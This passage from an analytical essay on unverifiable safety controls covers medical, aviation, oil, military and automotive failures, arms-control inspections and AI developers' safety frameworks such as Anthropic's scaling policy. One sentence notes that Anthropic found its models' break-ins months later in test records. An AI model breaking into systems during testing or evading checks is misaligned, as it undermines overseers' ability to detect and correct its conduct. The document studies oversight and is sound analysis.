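| Nimrod XV230 (2006) | A document that concluded the aircraft was safe | The contractor, its customer and an adviser | Kept flying with an old fire hazard | A fire in flight |
| Volkswagen (2015) | Emission controls that passed the official test | Anyone with a car and portable equipment | Bought, and allowed the sale of, about half a million cars in the US | Road tests by a university |

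### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, the machine fired an electron beam at a target with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, and a filter weakened and evened out the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous overdose.

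The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent protective circuits and mechanical locks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL chose not to duplicate all of these protections in the Therac-25 and relied more on software, which a single programmer had written over several years. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. The analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them.

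Eleven hospitals and clinics installed the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them died from the overdoses or their complications.

After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch that reported the turntable's position. It could not reproduce the fault and told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. But it told hospitals that a redesigned switch had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Leveson and Turner suspect that this figure came from the failure rate of the switch. If so, it did not account for the software, which they think probably caused the accident. Canada's radiation regulator and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer both asked for a position check that did not depend on the computer, but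 AECL did not add one at that time.

The claim helped persuade a hospital in Yakima, Washington, to keep using the machine after a patient there developed a striped burn in December 1985. The staff ruled out chemotherapy as the cause and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. When they asked AECL, it sent two pages of reasons why an overdose was impossible. The hospital's physicist later wrote that "with such an improvement in safety" they had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned. A second patient received an overdose there in 1987.

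In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. She made the change during the roughly eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets, and the software missed it. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The patient received an estimated radiation dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so the operator pressed a key to continue.

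AECL's engineers could not reproduce this fault either, and the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction and a second patient received a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will by typing fast enough. AECL reproduced it only after he explained that the typing had to be fast.

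The Therac-20 had the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, new students edited the settings in unusual ways and blew the machine's fuses, sometimes three times a week. But independent circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt. This is good evidence that the error became deadly because the hardware was missing. It is weaker evidence of why AECL left the hardware out, since Leveson and Turner say companies were also doing this to save money.

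Hospitals could test the Therac-25 but had no access to the reasoning behind AECL's figures. The FDA had required AECL only to notify it that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A US government study later found that the agency learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

AECL eventually hired a consultant to read the code. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the consultant found no errors in two of the most dangerous functions but could not be confident that none existed. AECL therefore gave both hardware protections that did not depend on the computer. A backup can work even if nobody can verify the main control, but it has to be independent of that control. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson writes that software often controls the hardware backups too.

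### Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Every MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one, so a false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct such a fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took ten seconds, and the result was "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that Boeing had not told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this test.

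The FAA could have asked for such evidence, but it had delegated some of the certification work to Boeing's employees. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* lists this conflict of interest among the committee's findings, along with Boeing's undue influence over the agency. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, and the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate rather than certifying it as an entirely new design.

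The belief that pilots could reliably correct a false reading made a second sensor seem less necessary. However, Boeing had evidence against this belief. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that the company changed neither the design nor the training in response. Pressure to cut costs and keep to the schedule may explain this better than trust in the pilots does. The regulator, the airlines and the pilots, by contrast, relied on an assurance they could not properly judge.

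The assumption would have been fairly easy to check. If one crew in ten would respond too slowly, testing 29 crews in a simulator without warning would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one slow response. Instead, the failure was discovered in service. The FAA became concerned about pilots' responses within weeks of the first crash but took no action, and a second crash followed. The two crashes killed 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

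### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. The last defence against this was the blowout preventer, a 350-ton stack of valves on the seabed. Its *blind shear ram* had two blades that were meant to cut the drill pipe like scissors and seal the well. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) explains that, to form a seal, the blades had to pass each other and press fully into the packing on the far side. The ram failed to cut the pipe. According to a Network Rail safety briefing, 11 people died, 17 were injured and the well flowed for 87 days.

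Even in perfect working order, a conventional ram could hardly ever cut through the thick joints between sections of drill pipe. Joints make up 5% to 8% of the pipe's length, according to the National Academies' findings in E&P's *Deepwater Horizon disaster could drive BOP redesign*, so a ram that closed at a random moment would meet one about that often.

It was also unclear how rams behaved in a blowout, when oil and gas are rushing through the pipe. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011) reports that in 2011 a federal panel recommended that regulators consider research on how a flowing well affects a ram's ability to cut. A test on a quiet well could confirm that the blades moved, but not that they would stop a blowout. The panel's recommendation suggests that companies and regulators had relied on rams without knowing well enough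 how they would perform in one.

It is harder to show that people took more risks because they trusted the preventer. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that risky decisions had contributed to it, according to KUNC's *Panel Spreads Blame For BP Oil Rig Explosion* (2011). Those decisions saved the companies a lot of time and money, according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*. The companies could have made them for the savings alone, without considering the preventer. To establish risk compensation, investigators would need evidence that engineers chose a more dangerous option because they expected the preventer to catch their mistakes.

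Trust in the preventer more plausibly affected the industry's long-term choices. Companies moved into deeper water while the preventer's basic design, which dates from 1922, changed relatively little. The National Academies attributed the slow progress to a lack of demand from regulators. Companies might have been slower to drill there if they or their regulators had believed the last defence was unreliable, but the value of the oil gave them a strong reason to go ahead anyway.

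### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a fire destroyed Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had just refuelled in the air, and leaking fuel had reached hot pipes. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech that the crew couldn't reach the fire and that no automatic extinguisher covered that part of the fuselage.

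Haddon-Cave had led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). It examined the aircraft's safety case, the same kind of document that researchers now propose for AI. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the defence company BAE Systems took nearly four years to produce the document, which cost more than £400,000. *The Nimrod Review* called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

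The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. But even 10,000 flights without a fire would only show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of one was below about 3 in 10,000 per flight, and would be little evidence of the risk in new conditions. In a 2013 speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Judiciary of England and Wales), Haddon-Cave described how the Nimrod had a history of fuel leaks and flew more heavily as it aged, while the ministry repeatedly extended its service life.

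The safety case listed the fire hazard, but BAE Systems left the entry "Open" and "Unclassified" and didn't tell the Ministry of Defence, according to the summary of the review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The ministry could have found the gap by reading the document critically, and it had engaged QinetiQ, a technology company, as an adviser. But neither asked enough questions, and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the ministry accepted the work with little challenge. Haddon-Cave later criticised "paper safety", including audits that check only whether people followed a process.

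The review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The false assurance gave people a reason to stop looking for a hazard that already existed. It did not lead engineers to build something more dangerous, because the hot pipes and refuelling equipment were on the aircraft long before anyone wrote the safety case. The air force would probably have flown the same missions without one.

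Haddon-Cave noted in a statement that the government had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in his *Nimrod Review* (2009) and set up an independent authority for military aircraft safety.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with illegal software, known as a "defeat device," so that their emission controls worked properly mainly during official laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants.

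Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) did the work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

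The ICCT wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving, and was not looking for cheating. It studied American cars because they had to meet strict limits. The project award was about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). That is less than a quarter of the lowest estimate for the most basic AI audit described earlier. The researchers did not need Volkswagen's permission, its code or access to its staff.

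Finding the excess pollution did not establish its cause. Volkswagen began a voluntary recall in December 2014, but its engineers did not admit to the defeat device until 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the university's report, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019). Other manufacturers may have cheated too. In a later review of European diesels, the ICCT found suspicious nitrogen oxide levels in 77% to 100% of the tests and vehicle averages it examined.

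The case is only weakly connected to risk compensation, because the engineers who installed the device knew what it did. Regulators and buyers were deceived, so dirtier cars reached the road. This is closer to Akerlof's market for lemons, except that most of the harm fell on people who breathed the air but had not bought the cars.

### What a collection of disasters leaves out

People remember these cases because the controls failed, but nobody has counted the unchecked controls that worked, so their failure rate is unknown. If five of ten products that relied on controls outsiders couldn't check had ended in disaster, relying on such controls would be reckless. If there had been 10,000 such products and the same five disasters, the rate would be 1 in 2,000. The accident reports would be identical either way. To know whether outside checks help, someone would also have to count failures among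 controls that outsiders did check.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators know which assumption failed, so they search for evidence against it. The ten-second simulator result now seems decisive, but a large aircraft project probably produces many worrying results that never lead to an accident.

The missing cases could also make unchecked controls look safer than they are. If the FDA heard of less than 1% of serious incidents in hospitals, other failures may never have led to an inquiry. Volkswagen's cheating might have lasted longer if the ICCT had chosen different cars. These cases show that trust in a faulty control can lead people to take more risk, but they don't establish how often this happens.

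### Steam boilers and the origin of TÜV

Steam boiler inspection in nineteenth-century Germany is a useful contrast, because many controls worked and someone counted the failures. In January 1865, a boiler explosion at a Mannheim brewery killed one man and injured four. According to *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV*, the boiler had too little water, too much pressure and a history of poor maintenance. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that a qualified technician could have spotted the fault.

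A year later, boiler owners in the region founded a society to inspect and insure their boilers. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* describes how they followed an English model and did so well that the authorities gave up state inspections. Similar associations spread across Germany and became the TÜVs, or technical inspection associations, which now test cars and many other products. Owners had another reason to join from 1871, when members became exempt from state inspections, according to Wikipedia's *Technischer Überwachungsverein*.

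TÜV Rheinland, one of the modern companies, reports 18 explosions among Germany's 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 twenty years later. By about 1900, 273 engineers were monitoring 89,000 boilers, according to TÜV NORD's *From DÜV to TÜV*. At the 1879 rate, that many boilers would have had about 27 explosions a year, so the risk per boiler had roughly halved. These figures come from companies with an interest in a flattering history, and better steel and workmanship probably account for some of the improvement. Even with inspection, explosions continued to level factories, including one in Eschweiler in 1881, according to a photo history by DW, the German broadcaster.

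The inspectors were only partly independent, since the owners paid for the associations. But each inspector worked for an association with many members, so no single owner could easily replace him with someone more lenient. This resembles the central fund that paid pollution auditors in Gujarat. Insurance gave the Mannheim society another reason to be strict, because it would have to pay for an explosion that its inspector could have prevented. Insurance may not have been essential, though, since the name of the Bavarian association, founded in 1870, refers to inspection but not insurance.

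Frequent, visible failures probably did the most to make the inspections reliable. When a boiler exploded soon after an inspector had approved it, everyone could see that he might have missed something. Explosions were also common enough to show whether inspections were improving. If better inspections had cut explosions from 18 a year to nine, a single year's figures would have been fairly strong evidence of the improvement, because without it a year with nine or fewer would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Without explosions, neither insurers nor owners could have told a good inspector from a bad one, but explosions alone were not enough, since boilers had exploded for years before the owners organised.

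The owners also lost their own property, and sometimes their lives, when a boiler failed. An engineer could examine the part that mattered, such as a corroded plate or a blocked valve, and expect it to behave much like the same part in other boilers.

The same kind of organisation can do worse when failures are rare. TÜV Süd came under scrutiny in 2019 when a dam in Brazil collapsed after its inspectors had declared the dam stable. A dam may stand for years after a poor inspection, so the inspector gets little feedback, and the dam's owner may want a certificate more than an accurate answer.

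Koivula and Tlaie propose the TÜV as a model for checking AI and want the institutions in place before the first disaster. They acknowledge that insurers would find AI harder to cover than cars, because one failure could cause harm around the world at once. Inspectors could still learn from smaller, more frequent failures, but only if they heard about them. Neighbours knew when a boiler had exploded, whereas Anthropic found its models' break-ins months later by searching its own test records.

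## Arms agreements and defences that could not be checked

Governments can hide weapons programmes, so rival states that promise each other restraint face the same problem as AI developers that try to pace their development. If neither side can check the other's promise, each has little reason to keep its own.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The British draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped both (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had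 a veto.

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Part of it ran through Biopreparat, a new and officially civilian organisation. Scientists used genetic engineering to try to make germs deadlier and resistant to antibiotics. According to Leitenberg, the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight plants stood ready to start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order, so inspectors who counted only finished weapons would have missed much of the danger.

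Estimates of the number of staff differ. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the total at about 70,000. Biopreparat had about 40,000 of these, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. The Federation of American Scientists gives a total of 25,000 to 32,000. It also reports that about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes, which may explain part of the difference.

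An early clue came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and foreign governments that suspected a leak had no right to inspect the laboratory. The programme came to light only in 1989, about 17 years after the treaty was signed, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its research centres, defected to Britain.

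Exposure did not end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British officials pressed the Soviet leadership up to 15 times to shut it down. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors. Talks on how to arrange the visits collapsed in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

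### Whether the missing inspections caused the expansion

In *Biohazard*, Alibek dates the build-up from Moscow's endorsement of the treaty in 1972. That timing might suggest that Soviet leaders saw a chance to get ahead while others disarmed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971 and gives other reasons for it. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen behind the West. He reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, wanted to preserve and modernise it. The armed forces also tended to copy any new American technology.

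None of these motives depended on a treaty without inspections, and the Soviet Union had started its first biological weapons programme in 1928.

Soviet distrust of the United States was another factor. The Americans destroyed their stockpile in front of journalists, and in August 1972 they showed a delegation led by the Soviet health minister round their former weapons laboratories. The minister complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons in secret and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some scientists thought these briefings were crude propaganda. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known the truth but may not have passed it on to military planners.

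The American government had encouraged the suspicion. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to send Moscow false messages about a continuing secret programme, and stopped only in mid-1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the messages had not influenced the decision. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme. This suggests distrust mainly gave Smirnov and Ovchinnikov an argument for something they already wanted, although planners who believed the KGB may have been sincerely afraid.

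On this evidence, the lack of inspections probably permitted the expansion rather than caused it. Soviet leaders may have relied on secrecy, since they approved the programme when they could expect a treaty that would not expose it. Inspections would have forced them to hide dozens of sites or refuse to sign, but they might well have refused, and could then have built the same programme legally. Nixon had already decided to disarm, so the treaty did not trick the United States into doing so. The Soviet documents on the decision remain secret, so historians cannot rule out that the lack of inspections played a larger role.

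### A missile defence that nobody could test

Some Americans thought the country should rely on defences instead, because they expected the Soviet Union to cheat on any treaty. In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", was a research programme for a system that would shoot down missiles in flight. Computers would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, and assign weapons, many of them in space, to thousands of targets.

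The software engineer David Parnas joined an advisory panel on these computers and resigned in June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) argues that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the SDI software. Parnas was not a critic of the armed forces in general. He remained a consultant to the Navy, for which he had helped to develop aircraft software (New York Times, 1985).

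His argument starts from how software differs from most other engineered products. A small change in the load on a bridge has a small effect, so engineers can test a few loads and infer the rest. A program can be in so many states that nobody can test them all, and a tiny change can make it fail completely. Programmers therefore work by trial and error. They test a program under realistic conditions, release it when new errors turn up slowly enough, and fix the remaining errors as people use it.

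Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test SDI, and the real battle would be too short for repairs. The enemy could also change its missiles and decoys on the day and destroy some of the defence's computers. Mathematical proof would not help either, because the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, and nobody knew enough about the attack to specify what SDI's program should do.

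The computer scientist John McCarthy replied in a draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that nobody could write a reliable specification. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* proposed dividing the work among many simpler, more independent systems, which would make each program easier to check and keep one failure from disabling the whole defence. However, Parnas had warned that programs that work separately can fail unexpectedly when they interact.

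Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to study the question. The office's report, *SDI* (1988), also concluded that dependable software would be very hard to develop because realistic testing was so difficult. It described a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure when the system was first used. The Los Angeles Times article *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* put this more strongly, reporting that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure."

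### What an unreliable defence does to incentives

Parnas concluded in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) that an untrustworthy defence would not allow the United States to give up its nuclear deterrent. He also expected the Soviet Union to respond. He told an interviewer in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987) that developing SDI would lead to countermeasures and more nuclear weapons.

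Uncertainty about a defence can increase the number of warheads that get through it. Suppose Soviet planners want to be sure that 1,000 warheads can reach their targets. If they think an American defence might stop half, they need 2,000. If the defence stops only 10%, 1,800 get through in a war, compared with 1,000 if the Americans had built nothing. If both sides had known the true figure, about 1,110 warheads would have been enough. Meanwhile, the Americans cannot reduce their own arsenal, because they have to plan for the defence failing.

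Even a poor defence might look threatening. Former defence secretary Robert McNamara thought Moscow's main worry was that SDI would let the United States strike first, according to The New York Review of Books. A defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. The Office of Technology Assessment said that if both countries had similar defences in space, each could have a strong reason to attack the other's defences first.

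Supporters argued that even an imperfect defence could make an attack less attractive, because Soviet planners would not know which warheads would get through. The government office in charge of SDI made this argument for the system's first phase, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought might destroy between a few and a modest fraction of the warheads. Reason's *Don't Trade SDI—For Anything* argued that a defence would become more important as countries disarmed, because no inspection could search the entire Soviet Union. If the Soviets secretly kept 100 nuclear missiles after the United States gave up its own, they would have complete superiority.

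The point about hidden missiles is a good one, since 100 extra missiles matter much more to a country with none than to one with thousands. But a country that disarmed because it trusted its defence would not learn whether the defence worked until it was attacked.

SDI did give the United States something to bargain with. The Heritage Foundation reported that in 1985 Gorbachev offered "radical reductions" in nuclear weapons if the United States abandoned the programme. Reagan refused, and their summit at Reykjavik in October 1986 broke down over SDI, according to The New York Review of Books. The United States ended SDI in 1993 after spending roughly $30 billion, without deploying the defence Reagan had described.

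The Soviet arsenal shrank from the late 1980s, so the build-up that Parnas feared did not happen then. This may be weak evidence about SDI's effect, because the country was running out of money and changing its foreign policy. Some historians think SDI helped bring down the Soviet Union, but SDI's first chief scientist disagrees. In the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he recalls that by 1986 the programme had few if any technical achievements that could have prompted a giant arms race. Later events fit Parnas's prediction better. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and built a much smaller system. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's response, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

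### Missiles and chemicals that inspectors could count

In early 1987, Gorbachev stopped tying a deal on medium-range missiles to SDI. That December, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

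Each country declared where its missiles were, and the other's inspectors counted them, watched their destruction and confirmed that the bases had closed. Each could also make short-notice visits to declared sites, with 20 allowed a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 in all. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, where they checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Because the treaty banned these missiles completely, finding even one after the deadline would have proved a violation.

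Some violations still went undetected for a time. East Germany revealed in 1990 that it had missiles of a banned type, which Moscow had supplied before the treaty without telling the Americans. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal show that detection does not guarantee a quick response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Wolfsthal (2020) is more positive, arguing in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements helped both countries step back from the worst of the Cold War arms race, although he also gives some credit to luck.

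The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers far more countries. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and international inspectors monitored their destruction. The United States was the last to finish destroying its declared stockpile, in 2023. Inspectors also visited around 240 chemical industry sites a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, but none had done so by 2025.

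Inspectors have been much better at confirming the destruction of declared stocks than at finding hidden ones, which are especially hard to detect when they amount to only a few grams. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. In 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. In 2018, a few months after inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile of 40,000 tonnes, someone used a nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

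### Why inspections can be too revealing

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a trade-off to explain why rivals don't agree to inspections more often. An agreement has to be transparent enough to catch cheating, but inspectors who can catch it may also learn things that would help their country win a war, such as where the other side's army is weak or how to attack a base.

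In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. If monitoring reveals nothing else of military value, an agreement can last when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In each period, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save through the agreement, G is what the cheater gains from the new weapon compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ, which is less than 1, gives future benefits less weight. The left side is the cheater's expected loss from the agreement's collapse, and the right side is its expected gain from arming.

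Monitoring has to be much more reliable when secret arming is fast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 2, G is 10, k is 0.38 and δ is 0.95. Monitoring then has to catch secret arming at least 75% of the time if arming has a 20% chance of success in each period, but only about 22% of the time if that chance is 10%.

Suppose the monitored state could safely allow enough access for a 50% chance of detection, but no more. It could make an agreement about the slower weapon but not the faster one. Without this limit, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could allow more access until the other was almost certain to detect cheating.

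Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main examples. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced other governments that Iraq had disarmed for good, which contributed to the 2003 war.

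Coe and Vaynman also examine arms control between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with the Iraqi case, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off may not have been decisive in every case. A state that intends to cheat can also claim to fear spies, and the Soviet Union did have biological weapons to hide. An outsider who sees only that a country refuses inspectors cannot tell whether it intends to cheat or is in a position like Iraq's.

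The attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because of this trade-off. In 1995, negotiators began work on a protocol that would have required members to declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators but would risk exposing the secrets of drug companies and of its own biodefence research. Other governments thought imperfect checks would be better than none, but the negotiations ended that year.

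The American objection had some merit, since the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. An inspector might learn a company's methods and still not know whether anyone there was breaking the treaty. But the government was also protecting secret projects of its own. In September 2001, journalists revealed that these included building a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study it. Officials called the work defensive, but some experts thought it might violate the treaty.

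### The conditions under which checking worked

Between the wars, the great powers managed to limit their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman argue that the warship limits worked because spies could reliably monitor construction, so the agreements did not need inspectors. In the successful cases, people could count the weapons, a cheater could not build many before others responded, and the checks did not reveal too much else.

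| What the agreement limited | Could others count it? | How quickly could a cheater gain? | What would checking expose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the wars | Yes, from outside | Over years | Almost nothing, because spies were enough |
| INF missiles | Yes, at bases and factory gates | Slowly, because it would need a hidden force of missiles and launchers | Some military sites, within agreed limits |
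| Chemical stockpiles | Yes, once declared | Slowly for a large stockpile, quickly for a few grams | Some industrial secrets |
| Biological weapons | Hardly, because a small culture can grow into a large one | Within a year at the Soviet reserve plants | Drug research and defences against germs |

Governments can partly create these conditions. During the INF negotiations, the United States at first demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site, but it dropped the demand in 1987, when it faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors having the same access to American sites. The complete ban on the missiles made narrower inspections more acceptable, because neither side could pass off an illegal missile as a permitted one. Many proposals for AI agreements start with computer chips for similar reasons, although inspectors can't tell what chips are running by counting them.

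## What AI developers promised and what outsiders could confirm

AI developers wrote most of their promises of restraint themselves, and no foreign inspectors are stationed at their sites. The most detailed promises are *safety frameworks*, in which a developer sets out how it will recognise that a model has become dangerous and what it will do then. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

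### Safeguards as permission to continue

A framework consists largely of if-then commitments. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, called a *capability threshold*, and the safeguards such a model needs. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer promises to delay. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, the threshold is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the developer must make sure that customers can't easily get the model to do so.

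Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, worked this way until February 2026. Staff tested new models for dangerous abilities. If a model was clearly below the next threshold, Anthropic could keep its existing safeguards. Otherwise the model needed stricter ones. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models were below the threshold for helping with chemical and biological weapons, so it switched on the stricter safeguards, including filters that screened users' requests and the model's answers. It went on developing more powerful models.

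A developer whose model crosses a threshold can therefore continue development once it judges the safeguards adequate, which makes the safety assurance a condition for building a more powerful model. If that judgement is wrong, the framework allows the kind of system it was meant to prevent. In most frameworks, the developer decides both whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate.

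### The case for imperfect promises

Holden Karnofsky helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, one of the organisations that later investigated the Hugging Face attack. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends publishing such commitments while they are still vague. In it, Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic full-time the following month.

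Karnofsky's argument starts with how other industries manage risk. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor's core. AI might do harm in many more ways, and the worst of them involve systems that don't exist yet, so there are no accidents to count. Mature methods for measuring these risks could take decades to develop. Some people want to stop AI development until those methods exist, and others want to delay regulation until then. Karnofsky thinks either approach would mean waiting too long.

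He proposes that developers treat risk management as they treat software, by releasing a rough version, finding its flaws and improving it. He argues that if companies did not make vague commitments today, they would probably make none at all. He suggests that critics look less at rigour and more at how often a company revises its framework and whether it settles the questions it left open. The companies were not doing especially well by that standard, since he found few public revisions by the end of 2024.

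Some evidence suggests that a rough commitment can change what a company does. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Anthropic made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it would have without the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. He is unsure whether the work deserved so much effort, and he worries that a focus on preventing theft of the company's models led it to neglect more ordinary security. This is one insider's account of a policy he helped design, though he volunteers these doubts himself.

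The argument for letting AI companies revise their safety promises is weaker from an outsider's perspective. If a company can rewrite its promise at any time, a rival can't rely on it when deciding whether to hold back. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because the rule had become inconvenient.

### Promises to governments

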